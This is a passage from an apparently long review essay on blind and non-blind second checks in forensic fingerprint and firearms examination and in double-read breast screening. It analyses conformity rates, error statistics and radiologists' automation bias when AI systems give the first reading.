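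Langenburg concludes that examiners resist bias towards false identifications better than bias towards erroneous exclusions or inconclusive results. He says that research has not yet shown a "Mayfield Effect", and asks whether the potential threat from bias justifies the cost of overhauling the system. His reading of the experiments is fair, but verifiers may do worse in casework than they did in the experiments. In the 2006 exercise, one identification in five was wrong. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, 99.8% of examiners' identifications were correct, so a verifier working with similar material would see a false one about once in every 500 identifications. An examiner who has rightly agreed with colleagues for years may look less carefully than a study volunteer who knows that the answers are being checked.

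### What a second examiner would catch without the first answer

Almost every experiment told verifiers an earlier answer, so the best evidence on blind checking comes from large accuracy tests, in which many examiners separately judge the same pairs of fingerprints. An FBI review committee had recommended such research after the Mayfield case. Ulery and colleagues, including two FBI scientists, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each from a pool of 744. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones from searches of an FBI database of more than 58 million people.

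The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a rate of 0.1%, and no two examiners made the same one. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* reports that the other participants compared those six pairs 143 times, correctly excluding the print in 116 comparisons and calling the rest inconclusive. A blind second examiner would therefore have caught every false identification in the test. Because no one repeated an error in those 143 comparisons, the true chance that a second examiner would make the same mistake on pairs like these is probably below about 2%.

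Erroneous exclusions were far more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Ulery and colleagues estimated that two examiners working separately would both wrongly exclude a matching pair 0.85% of the time, so a blind second examiner would catch nearly nine in ten of these errors. The figure would have been 0.56% if the errors had been spread evenly over all pairs, but many examiners made the same error on some pairs. In one pair, the suspect's print was badly distorted, and 15 of 18 examiners excluded it while none identified it, so a blind second examiner would most likely have repeated the error.

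Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, repeated the exercise with 156 examiners and the FBI's newer search system. They wanted to know whether a larger and better database would return non-matching prints that looked more like the latent print, and so lead to more false identifications. According to To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, each examiner was given 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching pairs, and was not told the proportions.

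Hicklin and colleagues found false identifications in 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs and erroneous exclusions in 4.2% of responses to matching ones. Leaving out prints that examiners rejected as unusable before any comparison raises these rates to about 0.24% and 5.0%, compared with 0.1% and 7.5% in the earlier test. Hicklin and colleagues saw no evidence that the newer system had increased false identifications. One participant made most of the false identifications, so their overall rate is a poor guide to how often a typical examiner makes them.

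Again, no second examiner repeated any of the false identifications. This result is stronger than the earlier test's because each non-matching pair received about 75 responses. Examiners repeated 15% of the erroneous exclusions, so a blind second examiner would have caught about 85% of them. That is similar to Ulery and colleagues' first estimate of nearly 90% and the 81% from their later analysis.

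These results also bear on why the FBI's examiners agreed. Separate examiners almost never make the same false identification on ordinary near misses from a very large database, so if several in a row did, that would suggest they had influenced one another. But Mayfield's print was unusually similar to the true source's, and the difficult pairs in the two tests may not have included any that were as similar.

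Neither test had a non-blind group, so they show how much blind verification can catch but not how much better it is than non-blind verification. In experiments, the difference is close to zero for false identifications, because non-blind verifiers also caught nearly all of them. It may be large for false exclusions, since blind examiners would have caught between 81% and 89% of them, while the non-blind analysts in Langenburg's six-person study caught none. Many laboratories do not have a second examiner check exclusions, partly because there are so many, so the errors that blind checking seems most likely to catch often go unchecked.

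Blind checking also produces more disagreement over correct answers. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, a second examiner working separately reproduced 85% of the identifications that the first had rated easy or moderate, but only 55% of those rated difficult. Mostly, the examiners differed over whether there was enough detail to decide. A laboratory that drops every identification a blind verifier fails to confirm would therefore lose many true matches. When one examiner identifies and the other excludes, siding with the exclusion is also a poor rule, because Ulery and colleagues found that the exclusion was more often wrong. The identification would be wrong more often only if non-matching pairs made up a very high share of the work.

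### Case information and a colleague's conclusion

In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (2024), Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues gave fingerprint experts and students different amounts of information about a case before they compared fingerprints and footwear marks. Withholding all the case information did not change the results, and neither did removing only the irrelevant parts. The experts were better than the students at comparing fingerprints, but no better at comparing footwear marks.

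This null result deserves the same weight as Dror and colleagues' positive one, and Pena and colleagues used more realistic information than the Mayfield story. Their result is evidence against the view that any background detail will sway an expert. The study did not test blind verification, because it varied what examiners knew about the case, not what they knew about a colleague's answer.

A suspect's confession or criminal record may make guilt more likely, but it contains no information about the ridges in a print, and an examiner can see that it is someone else's job to weigh it. A colleague's conclusion, however, answers the same question the verifier has been asked, and it comes from someone with the same training who has looked at the same marks. The verifier therefore has a better reason to follow it. An expert who is not swayed by confessions could still defer to a respected colleague.

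Case details and a colleague's conclusion also damage the evidence in different ways. If a confession sways an examiner, a court that hears both the confession and the fingerprint result counts the confession twice, whereas if a colleague's conclusion sways her, the court counts one examination of the prints as two. Removing the case details prevents only the first problem, and masking the earlier conclusion prevents only the second. A laboratory could reasonably respond to Pena and colleagues' result by spending less effort on redacting case files while still hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the verifier.

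According to the cascade model, a colleague's observations should help a later examiner more than the verdict alone. Langenburg describes a 2010 experiment in which some examiners saw a map of the features that a group of experts had agreed were present in a print, and others saw a chart of the experts' decisions. Both aids made the examiners' decisions slightly more consistent and had a slight effect on error rates. The greatest improvement was in marking features, which examiners with the map did more consistently and with fewer mistakes. One participant nevertheless felt that seeing other examiners' markings "yielded bias". The map came from a consensus of experts, whereas a verifier normally sees the markings of one colleague, who may have misread the print. In the Mayfield case, a verifier who started with Green's chart would also have started with his misreadings.

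## Blind and non-blind review of firearms comparisons in the Netherlands

Most examiners in the fingerprint experiments knew that researchers would check their answers. The best evidence for firearms comes from casework in the Netherlands, where the examiners' conclusions went into actual reports.

When a gun fires, its metal parts leave scratches and dents on the bullet and the cartridge case. An examiner views two bullets or two cartridge cases side by side under a comparison microscope and judges how similar and how distinctive the marks are. At the Netherlands Forensic Institute, the standard conclusion is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the marks would be if one gun had fired both items than if two guns had. Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues give the conclusion scales of three European institutes that report this way in *Cartridge case and bullet comparison*. If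 one step on such a scale covers ratios from 100 to 1,000 and the next begins at 1,000, two examiners who put the ratio at 800 and 1,200 would report different conclusions even though they nearly agree.

### Disagreement with and without the first conclusion

In a field study, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020) compared blind and non-blind review of firearms examiners' conclusions. Non-blind reviewers saw the first examiner's interpretation of the marks as well as the proposed conclusion. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, which supports defence lawyers, the examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence on 42.3% of proposed conclusions in blind review and 12.5% in non-blind review. According to the summary, the odds of disagreement were about five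 times higher in blind review.

Reviewers disagreed with the first conclusion in 42.3% of blind reviews and 12.5% of non-blind reviews, so disagreement was about 3.4 times as frequent in blind review. The odds of disagreement were 5.1 times as high, at 0.733 (42.3 to 57.7) in blind review and 0.143 (12.5 to 87.5) in non-blind review. The conformity rate of about 0.70 means that knowing the first conclusion removed about seven in ten disagreements.

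This calculation assumes that the cases reviewed under the two procedures were equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee in real casework. If the blind cases were 1.5 times as contentious as the non-blind ones, the conformity rate would fall to about 0.56. The blind cases would have to be more than three times as contentious to explain the whole difference.

Information about the crime is a less likely explanation, because the institute's firearms section keeps the written case information in a sealed envelope until the examiner has reached a conclusion. The main remaining information that could bias a reviewer is the colleague's conclusion.

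A difference in tasks may explain why the conformity rate was 0.70 among the Dutch examiners when none of the 28 experts in the fingerprint experiment copied a false identification. The fingerprint experts had to decide whether to endorse a match, whereas the Dutch examiners also had to grade its strength, which leaves more room for anchoring. A scale with steps can also make moderate deference look complete. If a reviewer's own judgement is one step away from her colleague's and she moves slightly more than halfway towards his, she ends up on the same step as him.

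*Interpol review of forensic firearm examination 2019–2022* (Mattijssen, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2023) treats the field study as evidence that non-blind review is biased, though some of the earlier conclusion's influence on reviewers may have been reasonable deference.

### Whose conclusion goes into the report

When examiners disagreed, the odds that an examiner's proposal became the final conclusion were about 2.5 times higher for examiners of higher professional status than for those of lower status. Mattijssen and colleagues describe this difference in status as one between reporting and non-reporting examiners. At the institute, a qualified technician may carry out the examination, but an expert signs the report and is responsible for its content.

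An odds ratio of 2.5 can make the difference in probability seem larger than it is. If one of the two proposals always prevails, the higher-status examiner wins about 61% of the disagreements and the lower-status examiner 39%. If the examiners sometimes settle on a conclusion in between, the same ratio could mean that the higher-status examiner's proposal prevails 50% of the time, the lower-status examiner's 29%, and a compromise the remaining 21%.

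Scurich and Albright write that disagreement is suppressed more when the first examiner outranks the second. The summary of the field study and the later Interpol review instead describe the status effect as an effect on the final outcome. The difference matters because hiding the first conclusion can prevent deference during the examination, but not in a discussion afterwards.

Blind review also leads to more of these discussions. Suppose the lower-status examiner wins 39% of disagreements under both procedures. In every 100 comparisons, blind review then produces about 42 disagreements, of which the lower-status examiner wins 16. Non-blind review produces 12 or 13, of which the lower-status examiner wins 5. Status still affects the outcome after a blind review, but lower-status examiners change the report more often because they have more disagreements to raise.

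When examiners disagree, the higher-status one may also be right more often. Among the ten examiners in the institute's blind tests, described below, the experts averaged 18 years' experience and the technicians seven and a half. If the experts are more accurate, a technician who gives way to them may improve the report. Readers should still be able to learn that the examiners initially disagreed. In Rhode Island, Nichols similarly recommended that if a third examiner settles a dispute, the laboratory should keep the dissenting opinion in its notes and perhaps in the report.

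### What the missing disagreements were worth

The field study had no ground truth, so the disagreements that disappeared may have been chances to catch errors or noise in the examiners' grading.

Research on test material suggests that much of the disagreement between examiners was noise. Mattijssen and colleagues review an experiment in which examiners judged 21 sets of cast replicas, so that everyone saw the same marks. On one set, 23.5% of the conclusions differed from the consensus. Almost all of the variation was between three kinds of "inconclusive": plain, leaning towards identification and leaning towards elimination. In another experiment, 77 examiners graded 60 comparisons of cartridge cases from Glock pistols. The average correlation between two examiners' gradings was 0.63 when the same pistol had fired both cartridge cases and 0.46 when different pistols had (1 would mean identical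 rankings).

A disagreement about strength can still matter. The examiners' gradings in the Glock experiment were poorly calibrated, meaning the strength they stated did not correspond well to how often they were right. In a separate experiment, 73 examiners showed signs of overconfidence. A second grading made without knowledge of the first would at least show how uncertain the strength is, whereas a reviewer who adopts a colleague's grade makes the strength look more precise than it is.

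The overall conformity rate is also a poor measure of serious errors. Suppose blind review of 1,000 comparisons produces 423 disagreements, 20 about whether one gun or two fired the items and 403 only about the strength of the evidence. Non-blind review produces 125 disagreements. These could include all 20 disagreements about the number of guns, in which case knowing the first conclusion did no harm on the most important question, or they could include none of them. The conformity rate is 0.70 in both cases.

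### Fake cases in the ordinary workload

To measure accuracy, the institute had outsiders submit fake cases with known answers as if they were real. *Design and results of an exploratory double blind testing program* (Kerkhof, Stoel and colleagues, 2015) reports 29 conclusions from ten tests in the first series, which began in 2010. None of the conclusions supported the wrong answer.

Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues (2018), in *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination*, describe a larger series of tests in 2015 and 2016. The Dutch police fired 137 cartridges from 40 pistols, 39 of them Glocks, and damaged some of the cartridge cases, for instance by driving over them. They divided the cartridge cases into 21 sets and submitted them as evidence from minor incidents. Eight sets supposedly came from Caribbean islands. Because St Maarten pays for the institute's services,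 the police also prepared a mock invoice for the sets attributed to it. The examiners knew that they might receive tests, but they recognised only three of the 21 sets as tests.

All 53 conclusions were correct. Kerkhoff and colleagues calculate that this is statistically compatible with an error rate of up to 6.8%. Only 22 could have been false matches, because one gun really had fired the cartridge cases in the other 31. By the same formula, those 22 are compatible with a false-match rate of up to 15%. Leaving out the three tests that examiners recognised reduces the 22 to 13 and raises the limit to 23%. Examiners recognised these tests partly because they contained cartridge cases from several guns of the same type, which is unusual in casework but necessary for testing false matches.

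At least two examiners worked on every test, so the results reflect the institute's final answers and are only indirect evidence about first examiners. If first examiners had been wrong in 10% of these conclusions and reviewers had followed them at the conformity rate of 0.70, about 7% of the final conclusions would have been wrong, and the chance of getting all 53 right would have been only about 2%. First examiners therefore probably got the direction wrong less often than that, which suggests that most of the 42.3% disagreement in the field study was about strength. The evidence is limited because the tests used a short form of examination that does not grade strength and included only cartridge cases, whereas the field study also covered bullets.

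In one test, cartridge cases fired from two different Glocks could easily have produced a false match. Both had scrape marks from rubbing against the edge of the hole for the firing pin, and several of the fine lines in these marks happened to align. Taken alone, the scrape marks gave some support to the wrong conclusion, but differences in other marks led the examiners to the right one. The first examiner also asked for a blind second opinion, which the institute allows whenever either examiner wants one. The colleague who gave it had helped to plan the programme and suspected a test, so this was not a perfect trial of blind review.

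The Houston laboratory's record is harder to interpret. *Blind testing in firearms* reports no unsatisfactory results in 51 fake cases with 570 determinations. But when the true answer was an identification or an elimination, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of comparisons, in some cases because of the quality of the evidence. Examiners who often answer "inconclusive" can avoid errors without being very good at telling guns apart. The Dutch examiners reached a correct conclusion every time, although differences in the material may explain part of the contrast.

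Secrecy matters in these programmes because people may behave differently in an open test. Peter Stout, one of the Houston researchers, said there seems to be "something different going on when they know they're being tested" (Undark, 2026).

### The wrong Glock in Rhode Island

In *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*, an opinion article in Scientific American, Scurich blames the Rhode Island error on non-blind verification. He argues that once the first examiner had declared a match, the others expected one and overlooked obvious differences. The checks were nominally blind, but the leaks Nichols described probably made them non-blind.

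The case notes suggest that the original examiner first compared the thirteen cartridge cases with one another and rightly concluded that one gun had fired them all. He then compared one of them with test shots from the Glock that the police had submitted. In this second comparison, the examiners relied on a chance alignment in the scrape marks, like the one in the Dutch test. Nichols found clear differences in the breech face marks, the firing pin impressions and the shape of the hole around the firing pin. To see these differences properly, an examiner had to tilt the cartridge cases under the light, a standard technique.

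A blind verifier who relied on the scrape marks could have made the same mistake. The experiment with 77 examiners used images of this kind of mark and deliberately included many difficult pairs. When the cartridge cases came from two different Glocks, about 11% of the examiners' definite answers were wrong.

The first examiner may also have expected a match before any colleague had reached a conclusion. He told Nichols that he would have identified the right Glock if the police had submitted both. Nichols inferred that the examiner was looking for the best fit among the guns he had, when he should have asked whether any of them fitted well enough. Blind verification does not remove that problem, because the verifier receives the same single pistol.

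Even so, knowledge of the first answer could have made a large difference. If the man who repeated the examination in 2024 was certain to repeat his earlier verification, only he in 2021 and the verifier in 2024 had a real chance to catch the error. Suppose that each would wrongly match these items 1% of the time when judging alone. If both knew the first answer and conformed at the Dutch rate, they would both accept a false match about half the time. If both were blind and erred independently, they would both make the false match 1 time in 10,000. The Dutch rate comes from disagreements about the strength of the evidence, so it may overstate how readily examiners accept a false match.

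According to Scientific American, a prominent American examiner testified in 2023 that in more than 50 years he had never seen a second examiner disagree with the first. Dutch reviewers who knew the first examiner's conclusion still disagreed with it one time in eight, though these disagreements may often have been over finer distinctions than an American laboratory would record.

Nichols re-examined 14 other Rhode Island cases and found no more false matches. The laboratory's managers told him that its procedures had caught a serious misidentification in the past. But verifiers had agreed with two "inconclusive" results, one of them in the original case, that Nichols would have called identifications.

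The laboratory suspended this type of firearms comparison in August 2024, and nearly two dozen criminal cases were delayed while laboratories in three other states repeated the tests. Rhode Island PBS reports that the Connecticut laboratory then found a problem with a second Glock identification from 2021. Rhode Island began sending new comparisons to laboratories in Texas and New Hampshire for verification, to reduce the risk of confirmation bias. Collin Geiselman, the state's chief public defender, doubted that this would make the results more accurate, because the outside examiners had probably heard about the error and knew why Rhode Island needed their help.

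## Second readers in breast screening

The Dutch firearms study could not establish whether the missing disagreements mattered, because nobody knew which examiner was right. In breast screening, it usually becomes clear later which reader was right. If the readers ask a woman back for further tests, a biopsy can show whether she has cancer. If they don't and she has cancer, doctors often diagnose it within the next few years.

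Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most recalls are false alarms. In 2024 the Dutch programme screened 874,391 women and recalled 20,002 (2.3%), and 6,303 of those recalled had breast cancer (Gommers 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*). In the United States, where usually only one reader examines each mammogram, the recall rate is about 10%.

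An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next round. The Dutch programme has about 2,200 a year. Programme sensitivity, the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that screening finds, is about 74% on these figures.

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, because others grow quickly between screening rounds or are hidden behind other tissue. Gommers cites estimates that radiologists missed 14% to 35% of interval cancers, where "missed" means that a suspicious sign was visible on the earlier mammogram. These estimates are open to expectation bias, because the people reviewing that mammogram usually know that a cancer followed.

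Blind second readers find cancers that first readers miss. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screens in the south of the Netherlands, where a recall by either of two radiologists was enough to send a woman to hospital. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. Those 82 cancers were about 12% of all the cancers the radiologists found, although only 13% of the added recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls. The invasive cancers added by the second readers were also more often of the lowest grade (59%, compared with 40% for the first readers), so some might never have harmed the woman.

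A second reader who defers to the first reader's "no recall" would miss some of those 82 cancers. Two large studies, one Dutch and one English, compared blind with non-blind second readers in routine screening.

### Alternating months in the Netherlands

From July 2009 to July 2011, the same Dutch region switched between blind and non-blind reading every month, covering 87,487 screens. Cooper and colleagues, who later ran the English study, found no other study that had directly compared the two procedures in a screening programme.

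The radiologists referred 3.3% of women to hospital when the second reader did not know the first reader's conclusion and 2.8% when the second reader did. Programme sensitivity was 83% with blind reading and 76% with non-blind reading. If blinding had no effect, a difference that large would arise about 1% of the time.

For every 1,000 women, blind reading found 7.4 cancers at screening, and another 1.5 were diagnosed before the next screening (interval cancers). With non-blind reading, the figures were 6.5 and 2.1. The totals are nearly equal, at 8.9 and 8.6, which suggests that blind readers mostly found cancers that doctors would otherwise have diagnosed later. The difference in cancers found at screening is weaker evidence on its own, because chance would produce a difference that large about 14% of the time.

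Blind reading also led to 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women. About one in five of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, close to the rate for recalls in general. The rest were false alarms, and some led to biopsies. Among women who turned out not to have cancer, needle biopsies guided by ultrasound rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens, and those guided by X-ray from 4.7 to 5.9.

Differences between hospitals or populations are unlikely to explain these results, because both groups came from one programme that switched conditions every month. However, the radiologists knew which condition was in use, so first readers may have changed their behaviour too, for example by hesitating more to recall women when a colleague was about to see their answer.

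The conformity rate in this programme was high. Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues, in *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, analysed a slightly smaller series of 43,184 blind and 41,743 non-blind screens. (BI-RADS is the standard scale for grading mammograms, and in the Netherlands 0 means the images are inconclusive.) The two radiologists disagreed about 830 women (1.92%) in the blind group and 346 (0.83%) in the non-blind group. That gives a conformity rate of about 0.57, compared with 0.70 for the Dutch firearms examiners.

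### Blind and non-blind centres in England

The English study covered 1,119,191 women at 43 screening centres between 2012 and 2014. No one assigned the centres to blind or non-blind reading. Second readers normally saw the first reader's opinion at 23 centres and did not see it at 14, while six centres used both procedures. For blind reading, the software replaced the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". Second readers could still look up the opinion in the paper notes, but rarely had time.

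Cooper and colleagues looked for alliterative error, in which one reader repeats another's mistake after seeing the earlier report. They found signs of it when the first reader had decided to recall the woman, but almost none when the first reader had decided not to. After a recall decision, second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases if they were blind to that decision and 33.0% if they were not, a conformity rate of about 0.15. A statistical model adjusting for the woman's age and for differences between readers and centres gave almost the same rate after a recall decision, 0.16, for women at their first screening.

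If all disagreements are counted, as in the Dutch calculation, the readers disagreed on 3.57% of women when the second reader was blind and 3.37% when the second reader was not. The conformity rate is therefore about 0.06, roughly a tenth of the Dutch rate. It is low partly because English second readers barely followed a first answer of "no recall", which is by far the most common.

Differences between centres probably do not explain why second readers agreed more often with recalls they knew about. First readers recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09% against 5.35%), and a higher share of those women had cancer (15.8% against 14.5%). These recalls should have been easier to agree with, but blind second readers disagreed with them more often.

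The evidence that blinding improved the final results is weaker. After arbitration, the centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blind and 4.16% when not. The positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 22.1% with blinding and 20.6% without. However, the first readers in the two groups already differed by more than this in recall rate, and by about the same proportion in predictive value. They judged before there was any second opinion, so blinding the second reader cannot have changed what they knew. Centres that blind may have more experienced readers or serve different women. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that first readers may behave differently if they expect a colleague to see their decision.

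The six centres that used both procedures allow a fairer comparison, because blind and non-blind readers there used the same equipment and screened the same population. Among the 179,573 women at these centres, the odds of recall were about 12% lower when the second reader was blind, similar to the result in the full study. But the first reader chose whether the second reading would be blind, and the second reader could change the setting. Readers who preferred blinding may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

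It is unclear whether blinding helped the English centres find more cancers. They found 8.8 per 1,000 women with blind reading and 8.6 without, and the model's estimate is compatible with a change in the odds of finding a cancer from a 3% fall to a 9% rise. After three years of follow-up, sensitivity was 82.4% with blind reading and 82.6% without. The English sample is large enough to conclude that a gain like the Dutch one, about seven percentage points, is very unlikely under English conditions.

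### What each programme did with disagreements

Blinding raised recall in the Netherlands and lowered it in England. One reason is that the programmes handled disagreements differently. In the Dutch study, a woman was recalled if either radiologist wanted it. In England, a third reader or a panel settled every disagreement, and at some centres they also reviewed women whom both readers wanted to recall.

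The table shows the results of both rules in both countries, per 10,000 women. The first two columns of figures show how many women both readers recalled and how many only one reader recalled. The next column counts all of these women as recalls. In the last column, the English figures are the actual results after arbitration. The Dutch figures there come from a later exercise, described by Cooper and colleagues, in which a third radiologist reviewed the disagreements. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

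| Readings per 10,000 women | Both readers recall | Only one recalls | Final recalls if every disagreement counts | Final recalls if a third reader or panel decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, blind | 144 | 192 | 336 | about 220 |
| Netherlands, non-blind | 202 | 83 | 285 | about 230 |
| England, blind | 312 | 357 | 670 | 396 |
| England, non-blind | 358 | 337 | 695 | 416 |

In the Dutch readings, blinding the second radiologist leads to 51 more recalls if every disagreement counts as a recall, but about 10 fewer if a third reader decides. Both radiologists recalled 202 women when the second could see the first's answer and only 144 when the second could not, so blinding turned many agreed recalls into disagreements. Those women are still recalled if every disagreement counts, but a third reader sends most of them home.

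The English readings do not show the same reversal. Blind reading has fewer recalls under either rule, because the first readers at blind centres recalled fewer women. To remove that difference, suppose the first readers recall the same number of women under both procedures. Let *x* be the number of women whom a non-blind second reader recalls only because the first reader did, and *y* the number whom she clears only because the first reader did not recall them.

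Blinding the second reader turns all these women into disagreements. If every disagreement counts as a recall, the first group goes to hospital as before and the second group now goes too, so blinding adds *y* recalls. If a third reader recalls a share *a* of the disagreements, the change is

*a* × *y* − (1 − *a*) × *x*.

In England *x* is about 30 per 10,000 women and *y* is close to zero. If the arbitrators recall one woman in five, blinding prevents about 24 recalls per 10,000. Under the Dutch rule, blinding the same English readers would have changed nothing, because a second reader's "no" could not overrule a first reader's "yes".

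The rule therefore explains only part of the difference between the countries. For recall to rise in the Netherlands, the non-blind radiologists there must also have followed "no recall" answers, which the English readers hardly did. If Dutch first readers recalled equally often in both kinds of month, *x* was about 58 and *y* about 51. Blinding would then raise recall under arbitration only if the third reader recalled more than 53% of the disputed women. In the later exercise, the third reader recalled about 40% of disputed women after blind reading and one third after non-blind reading.

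The rule may also have affected how much the second readers deferred. A Dutch radiologist who knew that her colleague had already recalled a woman could not stop the referral, so she had little reason to object. If she recalled a woman after her colleague had seen nothing suspicious, she alone would be responsible for sending the woman to hospital. An English reader who did the same was only asking for a third opinion. Neither study tested this explanation, and the countries also differ in how readily their radiologists recall women.

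Arbitration also causes some cancers to be missed. In the Dutch exercise, sending every disagreement to a third reader would have reduced sensitivity from 83% to 76% with blind reading, and from 76% to 73% with non-blind reading. Blind reading with a third reader would have had about the same sensitivity as non-blind reading without one, but with 220 recalls per 10,000 women instead of 285. A programme that reads blind can therefore find more cancers by recalling every woman the readers disagree about, or reduce false alarms by sending those disagreements to a third reader. These figures are projections, and radiologists reviewing old mammograms may decide differently than they would when a woman's care depends on the answer.

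Klompenhouwer and colleagues tested a compromise in which the third reader reviews only the disagreements that involve an inconclusive finding. They report that this would have lowered recall without lowering the number of cancers found or the sensitivity. The more suspicious disagreements, where a mistaken "no" from the third reader would do the most harm, would still lead to automatic referral.

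Both radiologists examine every mammogram whether or not the second is blinded, so the extra work from blinding comes afterwards, in arbitration. Based on the figures in the table, an English centre would have about 6% more disagreements to arbitrate, while the Dutch programme would have more than twice as many. Reading is a small part of the cost of screening. According to Coolen and colleagues, a Dutch screening examination cost €66 in 2014, and less than a tenth of that paid for the radiologists.

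Cooper and colleagues recommend blind reading for programmes that arbitrate disagreements. European guidelines used to recommend it too, but the version in force when Cooper and colleagues wrote recommended it only for research. In the Netherlands today, two radiologists first assess the mammogram independently. According to Gommers, if they disagree, one of them looks again and either recalls the woman or asks a third radiologist to decide. The radiologist who looks again, however, already has an opinion to defend.

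### When an AI system gives the first answer

Some radiologists now see an AI system's assessment while they read a mammogram, which puts them in much the same position as a non-blind second reader. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily "automation bias".

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI system that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

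The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* breaks down the results by readers' experience. Inexperienced readers chose the correct grade for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience gave some protection, but even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

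These differences overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, points out that the experiment had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. If very experienced readers would have been right 65% of the time on their own, for instance, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and the correct ones raised it by 17. A wrong grade also does not always mean a wrong decision about recall.

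Gommers's experiment did include reading without AI. Nine Dutch screening radiologists read the same 150 mammograms three times, at least 18 days apart. Half of the women had cancer. In one session the radiologists had no AI support. In another they immediately saw everything a commercial AI system had found. In the remaining session they immediately saw only the system's overall level of suspicion and had to click a button to see which areas it had marked. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the system was wrong, 48 of the 150.

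The measure of accuracy was the probability that a reader gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen woman with cancer than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. On the 102 mammograms that the AI system assessed correctly, AI support raised the radiologists' score from 0.90 to 0.97. On the 48 that it assessed wrongly, their score fell from 0.38 to 0.21 when they saw all the findings at once and to 0.23 when they had to ask for the marks. Across all the cases, the small improvement with AI could have been due to chance.

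Even without AI, the radiologists did worse than guessing on the 48 cases that the system got wrong. They tended to miss the same cancers it missed and to suspect cancer in the same healthy women it flagged. As with fingerprints that mislead both examiners, hiding the first answer would prevent only the additional errors caused by seeing it.

Making radiologists click to see the marks made almost no difference, but this was a weak test of whether the order of reading matters. In both AI sessions, the overall level of suspicion appeared as soon as the radiologist opened the case, so no one had to form an opinion before seeing it. Seven of the nine radiologists preferred to see the marks only on request, and three of those seven would have liked to request the overall level too.

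Radiologists may also search less carefully when a machine has found nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI system wrongly gave a mammogram the all-clear. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. These results are direct evidence of the selective search that may have misled the Rhode Island firearms examiners. They differ from the English screening results, in which a human colleague's "no recall" hardly affected the second reader. A screening reader already expects nearly every mammogram to be normal, so a colleague's negative answer tells her little. Participants in an experiment may treat an AI all-clear as more informative.

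In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had veterinary radiologists examine X-rays of animals with an AI tool. The radiologists either saw the AI's output from the start or recorded a provisional answer first. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Whether judging first makes a radiologist more accurate therefore depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree.

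Recording readers' answers before they see the AI output also shows researchers what the AI changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms on their own and then reassessed them with AI output. Their reasons for changing a grade were split fairly evenly between the AI drawing attention to something they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Trainees who noticed something they had overlooked had new evidence from the image, which greater trust alone does not provide. These two reasons would have been much harder to tell apart if the trainees had seen the AI output from the start.

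Large trials such as MASAI in Sweden, which Gommers describes, compare AI-supported screening as a whole with ordinary double reading. They therefore do not show whether a radiologist should judge a mammogram before seeing the AI's answer.

### Trust in an AI reader and in a colleague

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared how second readers responded to an AI system and to human colleagues. Four radiologists each read the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each case came with marks from a first reader, chosen at random to be either a commercial AI system or one of five other radiologists. The researchers also randomized whether the second reader was told which it was. The second reader then accepted, removed or added marks, and her decision was final. All second readers saw the first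 reader's marks, so the experiment measures how much they trust different sources but cannot show what they would have decided without those marks.

The AI system was a less accurate first reader than the human readers, mainly because it raised more false alarms. It assessed 74.0% of breasts correctly, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. The second reading raised accuracy to 80.8% after an AI first reading, a gain of about seven percentage points, and to 85.0% after a human one, a gain of only half a point.

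This was partly because the AI's first readings contained more errors to correct. But when Sossavi and colleagues compared cases in which the first reader had been equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were still about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human one. Radiologists were more willing to overrule the AI than a colleague. They knew its expected accuracy from a summary they received beforehand, so some of this scepticism was reasonable.

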